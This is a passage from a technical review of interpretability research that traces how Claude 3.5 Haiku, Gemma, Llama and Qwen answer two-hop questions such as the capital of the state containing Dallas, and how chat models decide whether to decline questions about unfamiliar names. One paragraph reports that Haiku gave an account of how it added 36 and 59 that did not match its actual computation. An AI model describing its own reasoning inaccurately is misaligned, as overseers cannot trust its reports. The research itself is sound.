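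The diagram also provides little evidence for or against the prediction that hops occur in order of depth. The researchers arranged the groups by the longest path from the prompt, not by layer, so the diagram doesn't show whether the two hops occupy separate ranges of layers.

### Suppressing one group at a time

To check the graph against the original model, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed five of the six groups, one at a time, by setting each group's features to −2 times their original values. They then recorded the activity of the other groups and the model's most likely next words. The table gives activity as a percentage of its normal level.

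| Group suppressed | Effect on the other groups | Most likely next words |
|---|---|---|
| None | All at 100% | Austin 98% |
| "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" fall to 0%, the rest stay at 88% or more | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33%, Springfield 3% |
| "Texas" | "Say Austin" falls to 21%, the rest stay at about 100% | Nothing above 11%; Austin 6% |
| "Capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" fall to 5% or less, "Texas" stays at 90% or more | Texas 66%, "the" 6% |
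| "Say a capital" | "Say Austin" falls to 18%, the rest stay at 91% or more | Texas 76%, Houston 3%, Austin 1% |
| "State" | The rest fall to between 41% and 96% | Austin 91% |

The two branches of the graph are largely independent. When the "Dallas" features are suppressed, the model still names a capital, but of the wrong state. It answers "Texas" when the "capital" features are suppressed, which is the correct completion of "the state containing Dallas is". These changes in output are better evidence than the changes in feature activity, because constrained patching guarantees some of the latter.

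For this prompt, the results support the prediction that the model represents the bridge entity and that the answer depends on it. Suppressing "Texas" reduces the probability of "Austin" from 98% to 6%, even though the features for "Dallas" in the prompt are still active.

Suppressing "Dallas" and suppressing "Texas" both leave "say a capital" mostly intact, but they have different effects on the answer. Without "Dallas", the model favors capitals of other states. Without "Texas", it spreads its probability over words such as "located" and "not". One possible reason is that some of the "Texas" features also represent the fact that the place is a US state, so pushing them to negative values disturbs the choice among all states. Replacing Texas with another state is a stronger test because it should produce one particular new answer, the capital of that state.

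The result for "state" fits the staged-operator account less well. In that account, the first step combines Dallas with the relation "is in the state of". Yet the model still gives "Austin" a probability of 91% when the researchers set the "state" features to −2 times their normal values. Dallas may bring up Texas largely by itself, because the two are closely associated in any context. The word "containing", or features outside the "state" group, could also supply the relation. A question about the *country* containing Dallas would better test whether the model uses the first relation to choose among the things it associates with the city.

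### How much the shortcut contributes

The direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" completes what biologists call a coherent feedforward loop, in which one element affects another both directly and through an intermediate, with both effects in the same direction. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied.

The staged-operator account predicts that such shortcuts contribute little. The suppression tests don't show whether that is true of this one. Suppressing "Dallas" cuts off both routes, because both start there. Suppressing "Texas" leaves the shortcut in place, and "Austin" nearly disappears, but this doesn't establish that the shortcut is weak, because at −2 times their normal values the "Texas" features push against "Austin" instead of just ceasing to support it.

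A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that the inputs to "say Austin" simply add up, and that "Texas" normally supplies a share $T$ of the total. After the intervention, that share becomes $-2T$ and the rest stays the same, so the activity of "say Austin" falls to

$$(1 - T) - 2T = 1 - 3T$$

The measured value of 21% then gives $T \approx 0.26$, and the same calculation for "say a capital" gives about 0.27. Nearly half of the input to "say Austin" would come from elsewhere, including the direct edge from "Dallas". The calculation shows that "say Austin" could lose 79% of its activity even if "Texas" normally supplied only about a quarter of its input. However, these numbers are not reliable estimates, because features have thresholds and the original model's layers do not respond linearly.

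Setting the "Texas" features to zero would be a fairer test, but it often has too little effect. Cross-layer transcoders may also make the direct edge look stronger than it is. The graph is inconsistent with the strict form of the account, which allows no shortcut, but the size of the shortcut's effect is still unknown.

### Replacing Texas with other places

To find features for another state, Lindsey and colleagues built a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The graph has the same structure, with "Oakland" activating "California", which together with "say a capital" leads to "Sacramento". They then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features from the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability.

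They repeated this with four other places, taking the features for each from a matching prompt, such as one about the province containing Vancouver. They held the "Texas" features at −2 times their original values throughout.

| Features inserted | City in the source prompt | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | +2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | +2× | Atlanta | 78% |
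| British Columbia | Vancouver | +8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | +8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | +8× | Constantinople | 93% |

These results strengthen the case that the model uses the bridge entity, since a disturbance that merely damaged the computation would be unlikely to produce the correct capital five times. They also put some limit on the strength of the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers did not suppress the "Dallas" features, so the shortcut could still favour "Austin", yet the inserted place determined the answer every time. However, they inserted the features for that place at two to eight times normal strength, so the shortcut could still matter in an undisturbed run.

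The swaps also test the prediction that the function for a relation works on an entity that researchers insert. The output changed as predicted, for both US states and other places. But the three places that are not US states needed interventions four times as strong as the two states did. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may "fit" less naturally into the mechanisms active in the Dallas prompt. If one general function applied "has the capital" to any place, it should work about as readily on China as on California, so this prompt may engage machinery specialised for US states. The difference could also arise because the word "state" in the prompt conflicts with an inserted country or empire.

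Even the two US swaps may have supplied part of the answer. The "Texas" group includes a feature for the state's law and government, which texts often connect with the state capital, and the "California" group may contain similar features.

The graph is also consistent with the rival account in which separate clues add up. In the graph, "capital" promotes the names of capitals in general and does not act on "Texas". This effect combines with the contribution from "Texas" at "say Austin" and at the output.

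Suppressing one clue leaves answers that match the other, such as Albany or Houston, which is consistent with this picture. A threshold in the "say Austin" features could still make them respond mainly when both clues are present, which would be closer to applying a function than to plain addition.

Five successful swaps aren't evidence for one of these explanations over the other. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) later reported that state swaps in Gemma 2 succeeded for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. These successes suggest that the effect is more general, but both explanations predict them.

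### Intermediate results in arithmetic

Reuse is easier to see in arithmetic, because researchers can specify exactly what a feature should respond to. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with 27. In the graph, a feature for "4 + 5" helps activate a feature for "3 × 9", which leads to 27. The number 9 is the unstated intermediate result, as Texas is in the Dallas question.

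The "4 + 5" feature also pushes the model to output 9 immediately, so the model has to avoid giving this intermediate result as its answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that seems to mark 9 as an intermediate step and lowers its score in the output. They are unsure whether this feature matters much, because its effect is weak in the graph and the strongest inputs opposing 9 come from error nodes. The model may be pushed to output "Texas" in a similar way, since "Texas" becomes the most likely answer when either "capital" or "say a capital" is suppressed.

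The lookup-table features for addition are also active in tasks that don't look like addition. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is active when the model fills in the year of a journal citation. The journal *Polymer* began around 1960, so its volume 36 dates from 1995, and the model has to combine the volume number with stored information about when the journal was founded.

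The researchers suppressed this feature in the citation and instead activated one for adding two numbers ending in 9. The model's top prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998, which had a probability of 67%. This is the expected result, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

The model uses the same stored sum in several contexts, but it uses different features for different pairs of digits. If the transcoder represents the mechanism correctly, the model reuses entries of an addition table rather than applying one general function for adding digits. The model could likewise use a memorised link from Texas to Austin to answer many kinds of question, so reuse across questions is weaker evidence for an operator than it may seem.

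### An unstated diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a medical question in which the bridge is a diagnosis. The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model has to name the one other symptom it would ask about, and its most likely answers are visual disturbances and protein in the urine. The prompt does not name preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder that involves high blood pressure, but both answers are signs of it.

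The graph nevertheless contains a group of preeclampsia features. Some respond most strongly to the word itself, others to discussions of the condition or its symptoms. Features for the patient's condition activate this group. Pregnancy contributes most, followed by blood pressure, while the pain, the headache and the liver results contribute much less. The preeclampsia features in turn activate features for further symptoms, including the two likely answers. The model also activates features for another possible diagnosis, a disorder of the biliary system such as an inflamed gallbladder.

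The researchers then set the preeclampsia features to −2 times their original values. Of the five feature groups for associated symptoms, four fell to 0% of their normal activity and one to 37%. The model now proposed asking about decreased appetite and explained that the case suggested a gallbladder or other biliary disease.

The biliary features stayed at 98% of their normal activity, so the biliary diagnosis seems to have determined the new answer because the competing diagnosis was gone, not because it had become stronger. This is good evidence that the diagnosis influences the answer, and it extends the first prediction beyond geography.

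The medical case differs from a chain of hops because several findings together point to the diagnosis, with no single starting entity, and because neither step has a unique result: preeclampsia has many symptoms, and abdominal pain has many causes. It is better described as several clues supporting competing diagnoses, with the best-supported diagnosis influencing the answer most. The staged formula, in which each relation turns one entity into one other, fits poorly. The study also reports no test in which the researchers inserted a different diagnosis, as they did with California, so there is no comparable evidence on whether the second step accepts a new input.

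Three further medical questions vary in how clearly the graph shows a diagnosis at work:

- A woman develops a severe headache at the gym, and the model would ask about neck stiffness. Headache features activate features for bleeding around the brain, which promote the answer. Features for symptoms of meningitis also become active, although meningitis is not very likely here.
- A young woman has a fever, a severe headache, confusion, sensitivity to light and a stiff neck. The model would ask about a rash. Features for a stiff or painful neck activate features for meningitis, which promote the answer.
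- A 45-year-old man has been tired and short of breath for a month, and his ankles swell during the day. The model would ask about chest pain.

The graph for the chest-pain question is the least clear. It contains features for two diagnoses, heart failure and acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart). The heart-failure features receive input from the swollen ankles and the shortness of breath. The features for acute coronary syndrome, which promote "chest pain", receive only weak input from any symptom, so the graph doesn't show why they are active.

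Chest pain is a useful symptom to ask about in this case because it is more typical of acute coronary syndrome than of heart failure. But Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model compares the two diagnoses in this way, or whether the danger of acute coronary syndrome affects the choice. The model might simply associate heart problems with chest pain. After answering, it wrote a sensible explanation listing conditions that chest pain could indicate, but this is not evidence of how it chose the answer. When the researchers asked the same model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, although its attribution graph showed a different method.

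The study presents graphs for these three questions without interventions, so the pathways in the graphs remain hypotheses. The researchers' general impression is that the model's medical answers often follow some logical steps but also draw on many rules of thumb in parallel, some more clinically sound than others. They chose textbook cases with an obvious candidate diagnosis and expect real differential diagnosis to involve much more ambiguity.

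### How far the selected cases generalise

The study concentrates on the minority of prompts whose graphs the researchers could interpret. This selection affects the predictions differently, and it favours the first one, because a question with a recognisable bridge makes a good case study, while one that the model answers from memory might leave nothing interesting to trace. For simple questions about capitals, at least, the Dallas graph does not seem unusual. An automated procedure in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) found a group of features for the unstated state or country in 97 of 100 such questions. Finding the group doesn't establish how much the answer depends on it, and the result may not extend to more obscure facts, since capitals are among the best-known facts about any place.

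The selection also favours short chains. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method fails on long internal reasoning because the method's errors accumulate. Obscure entities are also a problem, since the transcoder may never have learned features for them. These graphs are therefore hardest to use on questions with three or more hops, where Liu and colleagues report reversals of the expected order. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how many steps a model can complete in one forward pass.

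## The state-capital question traced in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers cannot rerun Anthropic's analysis of the Dallas question. The analysis also depends on a trained transcoder, which may misrepresent the model's computation. Researchers have since traced the same question in models with public weights, some using the models' own neurons instead of transcoder features. If the two-step route were specific to Haiku or its transcoder, it should not reappear in this work.

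### Gemma-2-2B

Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released Circuit Tracer, a public library that builds attribution graphs for small open models. The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues describes a graph for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". "Texas" features became active first, followed by "say Austin" features. As in Haiku, the graph also had direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

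The Gemma result adds to the Haiku one because the prompt's word order is different. In the Haiku prompt, "capital" comes before "Dallas" and can affect how the model processes the city's name. In the Gemma prompt it comes afterwards, so it can't affect what the model retrieves at "Dallas". If the model has a compound link from Dallas to the capital of its state, it can apply that link only at a later position.

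Circuit Tracer first used per-layer transcoders and later added cross-layer ones, which can make direct shortcuts look stronger than they are. The state swaps in Gemma 2 described earlier provide some causal evidence for the step through Texas.

### Tracing through raw neurons

Researchers can avoid transcoders altogether by tracing through the model's neurons. Many had assumed that this would give large, unreadable circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that the problem lies partly in where earlier studies looked. In Llama models, an MLP layer computes

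$$h = \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and $\text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. Each coordinate of $h$ is the activation of one neuron. The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ combines these activations into the layer's output. Earlier circuit studies mostly used this output, whereas Arora and colleagues use $h$. The nonlinear operations act on each coordinate of $h$ separately, which makes the model more likely to keep distinct quantities in distinct coordinates.

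They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", not "has". They ranked the neurons by importance and set all but the highest-ranked to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and circuits of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller. With an older ranking method, circuits built from MLP outputs had to be about 100 times as large as those built from neuron activations.

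The ranking comes from a method called RelP, short for "relevance patching". For a neuron $v$ and an input $x$, its score is

$$\text{RelP}_v(x) = v(x)\,\frac{\partial\, m(x)}{\partial v}$$

where $v(x)$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ is the quantity to explain, such as the score of a candidate next token. The derivative measures how much $m$ changes when the activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the activation estimates how much of $m$ the neuron supplied.

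This estimate can be poor in an ordinary transformer because the derivative changes as the activation changes. RelP therefore computes the derivative while holding the attention patterns and normalisation divisors fixed, as the transcoder method does. It also holds fixed the factor $\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)$ inside SiLU.

Because RelP keeps the MLP instead of replacing it, one multiplication remains: with the frozen factor written as $s$, the activations are $h = s \odot (W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)$. Because $x$ appears twice, multiplying the input by the derivative gives

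$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\,x = 2h$$

so the contributions add up to twice the true activation. For example, suppose the frozen factor is 1 and the two other factors are 2 and 3. The activation is 6, but the first factor would get $2 \times 3 = 6$ and the second $3 \times 2 = 6$, for a total of 12. RelP halves derivatives at such multiplications, which gives each factor 3. The equal split is a convention, chosen because it keeps the totals correct from layer to layer.

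An edge between two neurons is calculated the same way, with the later neuron's activation in place of $m$. To count only direct effects, Arora and colleagues block derivatives from passing through the MLPs in between. These graphs need no error nodes, because no trained component replaces the MLPs and the frozen model reproduces the original output exactly. Like the transcoder graphs, they leave the attention patterns unexplained.

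### Six groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues applied the method to 50 questions about state capitals, using the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Each question had the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", and the model's reply began with "Answer:" so that its next word would be the answer. They kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. They excluded 12 neurons by hand because they were active in every task and at many positions.

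For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. The researchers then picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the six groups of the Haiku graph. Language models had written the descriptions in an earlier project, summarising what activates each neuron. The layers run from 0 to 31.

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Some of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 2 | 0, 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
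| "State" | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 | "State" in English or several languages; statehood |
| "Capital" | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 | "Capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| "Texas" | 2 | 6, 21 | Texas |
| "Say a capital" | 4 | 17, 21, 23, 23 | All mention "capital" |
| "Say Austin" | 3 | 30, 31, 31 | One is for words ending in "un" |

The layer numbers allow a rough check on the order of the hops, which the Haiku diagram did not. One "Texas" neuron is in layer 6, well below the "say Austin" neurons in layers 30 and 31, which fits the staged-operator account. The other is in layer 21, above the first "say a capital" neuron in layer 17, so the groups don't form clean stages. The table lists only two "Texas" neurons, too few to show where the first hop ends.

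### Steering the groups and a single neuron

To test each group, Arora and colleagues steered the model by multiplying the activations of all neurons in the group by a constant between −4 and 4, then recorded the new prediction. Steering changed the most likely answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state, as expected if the group represents which state the question is about.

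They chose one constant for each group from a wide range, so these results have the same limitation as the strong pushes on Haiku's features.

The next test was more demanding because it used one neuron across the whole set of questions. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group. According to its description, it responds to "is" in phrases about state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2. For most of the questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

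The result shows that the model reuses a component across questions about different states. Such a component would have no obvious use in a model that had memorised a wholly separate link from each city to its state's capital. Arora and colleagues go further and take the result as evidence that the hidden states implement the step from a state to its capital. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it also fits the account in which separate clues add up. If the neuron only promotes capitals in general, weakening it would leave "Texas" as the strongest Texan answer, as the experiment found. To show that the neuron helps apply a function, one would need evidence that its effect depends on which state the model has represented.

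### What the hand selection leaves open

The 23 neurons make up 9% of the 257 in the circuit. Arora and colleagues call the match with the Haiku groups striking because the model and the units of analysis are both different. But they chose neurons for their readable descriptions and already knew which six groups to look for. The other 234 neurons might perform the same roles less readably, or form other routes to "Austin". The steering tests show that the chosen neurons matter but don't show that they are sufficient. Setting all the other neurons to their average activations would test this directly, by showing whether the model still answers "Austin". The researchers ran a similar test for subject-verb agreement.

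Some group boundaries are also uncertain. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron for various places in Texas, which could just as well belong to the "Texas" group. That would blur the distinction between the starting entity and the bridge entity that the two-step interpretation depends on.

The circuit is also hard to interpret because it explains the combined score of five candidate tokens, and "Texas" is itself a likely answer to the Dallas question. A "Texas" neuron could therefore enter the circuit because it promotes "Texas" as an answer, without helping the model find Austin. The steering result is evidence that this isn't the full explanation, since suppressing the group changes which capital the model names.

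### Swapping Dallas for Oakland

Researchers can rely less on judgement if they test what each unit responds to across many prompts. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, did this for cross-layer transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B. A language model generates a list of concepts that may matter for a graph, such as Texas or "capital", and writes short prompts that vary them. The pipeline measures each feature's activity on these prompts and classifies the feature by fixed rules. For example, a feature in layer 7 or above that peaks mostly on words like "is" counts as promoting a particular output. Birardi estimates that this takes 10 to 20 minutes per graph, compared with about two hours for an experienced researcher by hand.

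The test most relevant to reasoning hops compared a prompt about Dallas with a matching one about Oakland. Of the 39 features in the Dallas graph, 25 (64%) had nearly the same pattern of activity on the Oakland prompt. The average layer of these features was 6.3 out of 26, compared with 16.4 for the other 14. The 25 features mostly represented shared words and relations, such as "capital" and "containing", while most of the other 14 promoted specific outputs, such as "Austin" or "Texas".

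Birardi sees this as a shared backbone in early layers, followed by specialised layers that produce the output. Much of the transfer has a simpler explanation. Two prompts that differ only in the city are identical up to that word, so any feature active on the earlier words must have the same activity in both. Transferred features had an average overlap of exactly 1.000, as expected from this explanation. More relevant to the staged-operator account would be a feature that takes either Texas or California as input and helps produce the right capital for each. Counting the features that transfer does not isolate features of this kind.

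The paper is also inconsistent about the wording of the prompt. It gives the Dallas version as "The capital of Texas is", which names the bridge entity and needs only one hop. But its feature groups include "Dallas" and "containing", which suggest the two-hop version.

The simplified graph for the Dallas prompt had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.57, down from 0.90 and 0.72 for the full graph. Averaged over five prompts, including ones about sport and anatomy, the simplified graphs scored 0.83 and 0.54. These scores depend on which features the graph includes, so they don't show whether the groups or their labels are right. To test the groups, Birardi compared them with groups formed by similarity of activation, using a prompt about Michael Jordan. Features in the same rule-based group peaked on the same word more often than features in the same similarity-based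 group (0.425 against 0.183 on a consistency measure).

Birardi calls the results "descriptive rather than inferential" and the validation correlational. The transfer figures come from one pair of prompts, and the paper includes no interventions. Birardi also tuned the rules on prompts that appear in the evaluation, so rules chosen in advance might do worse.

### Automatic groups and their effects

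Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated both the grouping and the description of neurons in their own method. For each neuron $f$, the ADAG pipeline computes two profiles:

$$\text{Attr}_i(f) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j(f) = f\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial f}$$

One profile records how much each prompt token $x_i$ contributed to the neuron, and the other records how much the neuron contributed to the score $y_j$ of each likely output token. The pipeline groups neurons only if both profiles are similar, as measured by the harmonic mean of the two similarities. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 but an output similarity of 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. The pipeline therefore separates a neuron that promotes "Austin" from one that suppresses it, even if "Dallas" activates both.

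One language model then proposes descriptions of each group, and another tries to predict the profiles from the descriptions alone. On the hand-made groups for the Dallas question, automatic descriptions of the inputs predicted about as well as an expert's, with mean correlations of 0.774 and 0.779 respectively. Automatic descriptions of the outputs predicted better than the expert's, with mean correlations of 0.812 and 0.648.

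Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on all 50 questions and set the number of groups to 64 by hand. They then set each group's activations to zero, a milder test than reversing them. The table shows the effects of the two kinds of group that mattered most for the Dallas question, and of their counterparts in two other questions.

| Correct answer | Without the group for capital names | Without the group for the city and its state |
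|---|---|---|
| Austin | Texas 93.4% | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| Sacramento | California 87.1% | Sacramento 89.1%, "Los" 7.3% |
| Atlanta | Georgia 96.5% | Georgia 75.8%, Atlanta 5.5%, Columbia 4.9% |

With no groups removed, the model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing any of the other 23 groups listed for this question left that probability at 87.9% or more. These two groups therefore stand out even though no one selected them for readable labels.

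Removing the group for the city and its state has less effect than the strong interventions on Haiku might suggest. "Austin" remains the most likely answer, and "Sacramento" hardly changes. The group contains neurons for both Dallas and Texas, so removing it should weaken the shortcut as well as the two-step route, and the result therefore doesn't show that shortcuts supply the rest of the answer. The remaining support may come from neurons in other groups or below the 0.5% threshold, or from attention heads, which can carry information about "Dallas" forward without these neurons.

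ADAG's grouping method also makes it hard to separate the starting entity from the bridge. The word "Texas" is not in the prompt, so the input to a neuron that represents Texas must come mostly from "Dallas". If the neuron also promotes "Austin", its input and output profiles look much like those of a "Dallas" neuron. Grouping neurons by what they respond to in other texts would help, but ADAG avoids this because many neurons depend on distant words that examples from those texts tend to miss.

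The Atlanta question shows a different kind of failure. Removing the groups that have almost no effect leaves "Georgia" at about 63% and "Atlanta" at 34%, so the undisturbed model probably also ranks the bridge entity above the answer. It seems to complete the first hop and then name the state, although "Georgia" could also be the start of a longer reply. Removing a group that promotes state names made "Atlanta" the top answer, at 44% to 34% for "Georgia". The model seems to have more trouble choosing which place to output than finding either one.

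The clear effects seen on the state-capital question may not be typical. When Arora and colleagues used ADAG on the sum 18 + 24, neither removing nor doubling any single group changed the model's top answer. Either the model spreads addition over many groups that can replace one another, or the grouping method splits the units that matter across groups.

### Qwen3 32B and other models

Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Qwen3 32B, a newer open model with four times as many parameters. They found its circuit cleaner overall. The main components were a broad group for capitals, groups for particular states, and a group that suppresses state names.

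Setting one group of neurons to zero reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%. The most likely next tokens became "O", "S" and "Sac", probably the beginnings of other capitals such as Oklahoma City and Sacramento. The group's automatic label, "Austin Dallas capital", includes the start and end of the chain but leaves out Texas. The result shows that the group is important for choosing the right capital, but not that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, since zeroing neurons that simply promote "Austin" could have the same effect.

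*ACE* (2025), a study of how to edit facts in multi-hop questions, reports further evidence of sequential steps in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. It found that "query" neurons activate "value" neurons with interpretable meanings one after another along the chain. Some of the query neurons represent the unstated entity, which fits the staged-operator account. Others represent components of the final answer, so the sequence may not match the account's stages exactly.

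There appears to be no published attribution graph of a multi-hop question for a frontier model released in 2026. Larger models may rely more on memorised compound facts because they can store more of them, or they may complete more hops because they have more layers. The existing graphs don't show which effect is stronger.

### What recurs and what differs

A representation of the bridge entity appears in the hand-labelled graphs of Haiku, Gemma and Llama. It is also common across the 100 questions in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, half of which had a US state as the bridge and half a country. The automatic procedure missed the bridge in three graphs, but reviewers found features for it in two of them.

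Haiku and Llama also both tend to answer with the state when researchers remove the components that promote capitals. The two experiments used different units and different strengths of intervention, so this shared result is informative. It suggests that the choice of place and the choice of "a capital" are partly separate in both models. In Qwen, by contrast, the most likely next tokens after researchers removed its broad group for capitals were formatting marks, "City" and "Dallas", and "Texas" was not among the top five.

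The "state" group had little influence on the top answer in Llama, as in Haiku, so it is uncertain whether the first relation guides what either model retrieves about Dallas.

Like Haiku, the open models contain components that suppress likely answers. Removing one group of these components in Llama raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%. A group in Qwen suppresses state names, which may help keep the model from answering with the bridge entity, "Texas". Removing that group raised the probability of "Texas" to only 0.7%, so its effect on this question is small.

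Shortcuts from Dallas to Austin appear in the transcoder graphs of Haiku and Gemma. The neuron experiments in Llama and Qwen don't measure how strong such shortcuts are, because the neuron groups that matter most mix the city with the state or the answer. To separate the shortcut from the route through Texas, researchers would need to set "Texas" neurons to zero while leaving "Dallas" neurons intact.

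## Circuits that recognise entities and register whether they are known

To answer a multi-hop question, a model must first recognise the name the question starts from. Recognition can mean joining the name's tokens into one entity and attaching the facts the model has learned about that entity, which every hop requires. It can also mean registering whether the name is familiar, a signal a chat model can use to choose between answering and declining. A name can be familiar even when the model lacks the fact in question, so each kind of recognition needs its own evidence.

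### From a name to an attribute

Most names are several tokens long, and neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the basketball player. Because information only moves forward through the text, the last token of the name is the earliest position where the model can combine the two. Geva and colleagues (2023), and Nanda and colleagues in *Fact Finding* (2023), studied how models recall facts from such names. Early attention heads bring the parts of the name together at its last token. Early MLP layers add information associated with the entity to that position. Later attention heads extract attributes from it and move them to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

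Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar circuit in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. One run had a prompt about a player the model knows, such as LeBron James, and the other had the same prompt about a player it does not know. They copied activations from the first run into the second, one location at a time, and measured how much of the original answer came back:

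$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D(\text{unknown player, with the copied activation})}{D(\text{known player})}$$

Here $D$ is the score of the known player's answer ("Lakers") minus the score of the answer the model gives for the unknown player ("Warriors"). A recovery of 1 means the copied activation fully restores the original difference. Two attention heads in the 2B model mattered for every entity type tested. The table lists some of the words these heads promote.

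| Entity | Layer 18, head 5 | Layer 20, head 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kawhi Leonard, a basketball player | Clippers, Niagara, Raptors | NBA, basketball, Clippers |
| Detmold, a German town | Westfalen, Lancaster, Volkswagen | German, Germany, Westfalen |
| "Boombastic", a song | Jamaican, Reggae, Caribbean | reggae, Jamaican, music |

Each head promotes several associations together, some of them loose, such as "Lancaster" for Detmold. In the staged-operator account, a function takes an entity and a relation and returns one further entity. A head that promotes a league, a sport and a team together does not do this alone, so something else has to favour the kind of answer the question requires.

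An attribution graph of a one-hop question shows where that preference can come from. The 18-layer research model described earlier completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% probability. One branch of its graph starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and activates features for basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Suppressing the main group of features in either branch greatly lowers the score of "basketball" but has much less effect on the main group in the other.

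This is the same arrangement as in the Dallas graph, with Michael Jordan in place of Texas. In both graphs, the entity and the relation contribute separately, which fits the account that clues add up. The Jordan graph also has direct edges from "Michael Jordan" to the answer, which pass only through attention heads, so even a single hop has more than one route.

The features grouped under Michael Jordan's name vary in how specific they are to it. One feature in the first layer already responds to the pair of tokens "Michael Jordan". Another responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name, but researchers included it because it was active on the name and had a relevant effect.

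Enrichment also creates a difficulty for longer chains of reasoning. The lowest layers can enrich Dallas because it has a token in the prompt, but a bridge entity such as Texas has no token there and forms only partway up the network, so it may get less enrichment, or none.

### The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues studied familiarity by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku about Michael Batkin, a name it does not connect with any athlete. The model continues the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a reasonable guess because the name of a sport would almost certainly come next in ordinary text. When they asked the same question in chat format, the model apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure. Fine-tuning teaches chat models to avoid such guesses.

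The attribution graph for the first word of the apology has two competing pathways. Features for sports promote the name of a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology more strongly. In other texts, the "can't answer" features are active when the assistant questions the premise of a request or lacks the information to respond.

In the graph, features that are active on almost any chat prompt directly activate the "can't answer" features, so the model appears to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names also activate the "can't answer" features. These unfamiliar-name features receive input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names, which suggests that they too are on by default whenever a name appears.

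The model therefore answers only if something turns the default off. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate features for known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, which become weaker or inactive.

A simple formula shows how the parts fit together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not something that Lindsey and colleagues fitted to data:

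$$c = \max(0,\; b + u - k)$$

The activity $c$ of the "can't answer" features is the chat default $b$, plus the contribution $u$ of unfamiliar-name features, minus the suppression $k$ from known-entity and known-answer features, with a minimum of zero. Suppose $b = 1$. For Batkin, $u = 1$ and $k = 0$, so $c = 2$ and the model declines. For Jordan, $u = 0$ and $k = 3$, so the sum is negative, $c = 0$, and the model answers.

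Lindsey and colleagues tested the suppression in both directions. When they activated the known-entity and known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model stopped declining and named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The first result separates familiarity from retrieval, because the added features made the model answer without giving it a fact to answer with.

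Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question, however, did not make the model decline. This is consistent with the formula, since $1 + 1 - 3$ is still negative. If the known-entity features suppress strongly, moderately activating the unfamiliar-name features is not enough to overcome them. But the researchers generally needed strengths well above the features' original activity to get interesting effects, and they infer that their features and connections capture only part of the mechanism.

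### Known and unknown entities in Gemma and Llama

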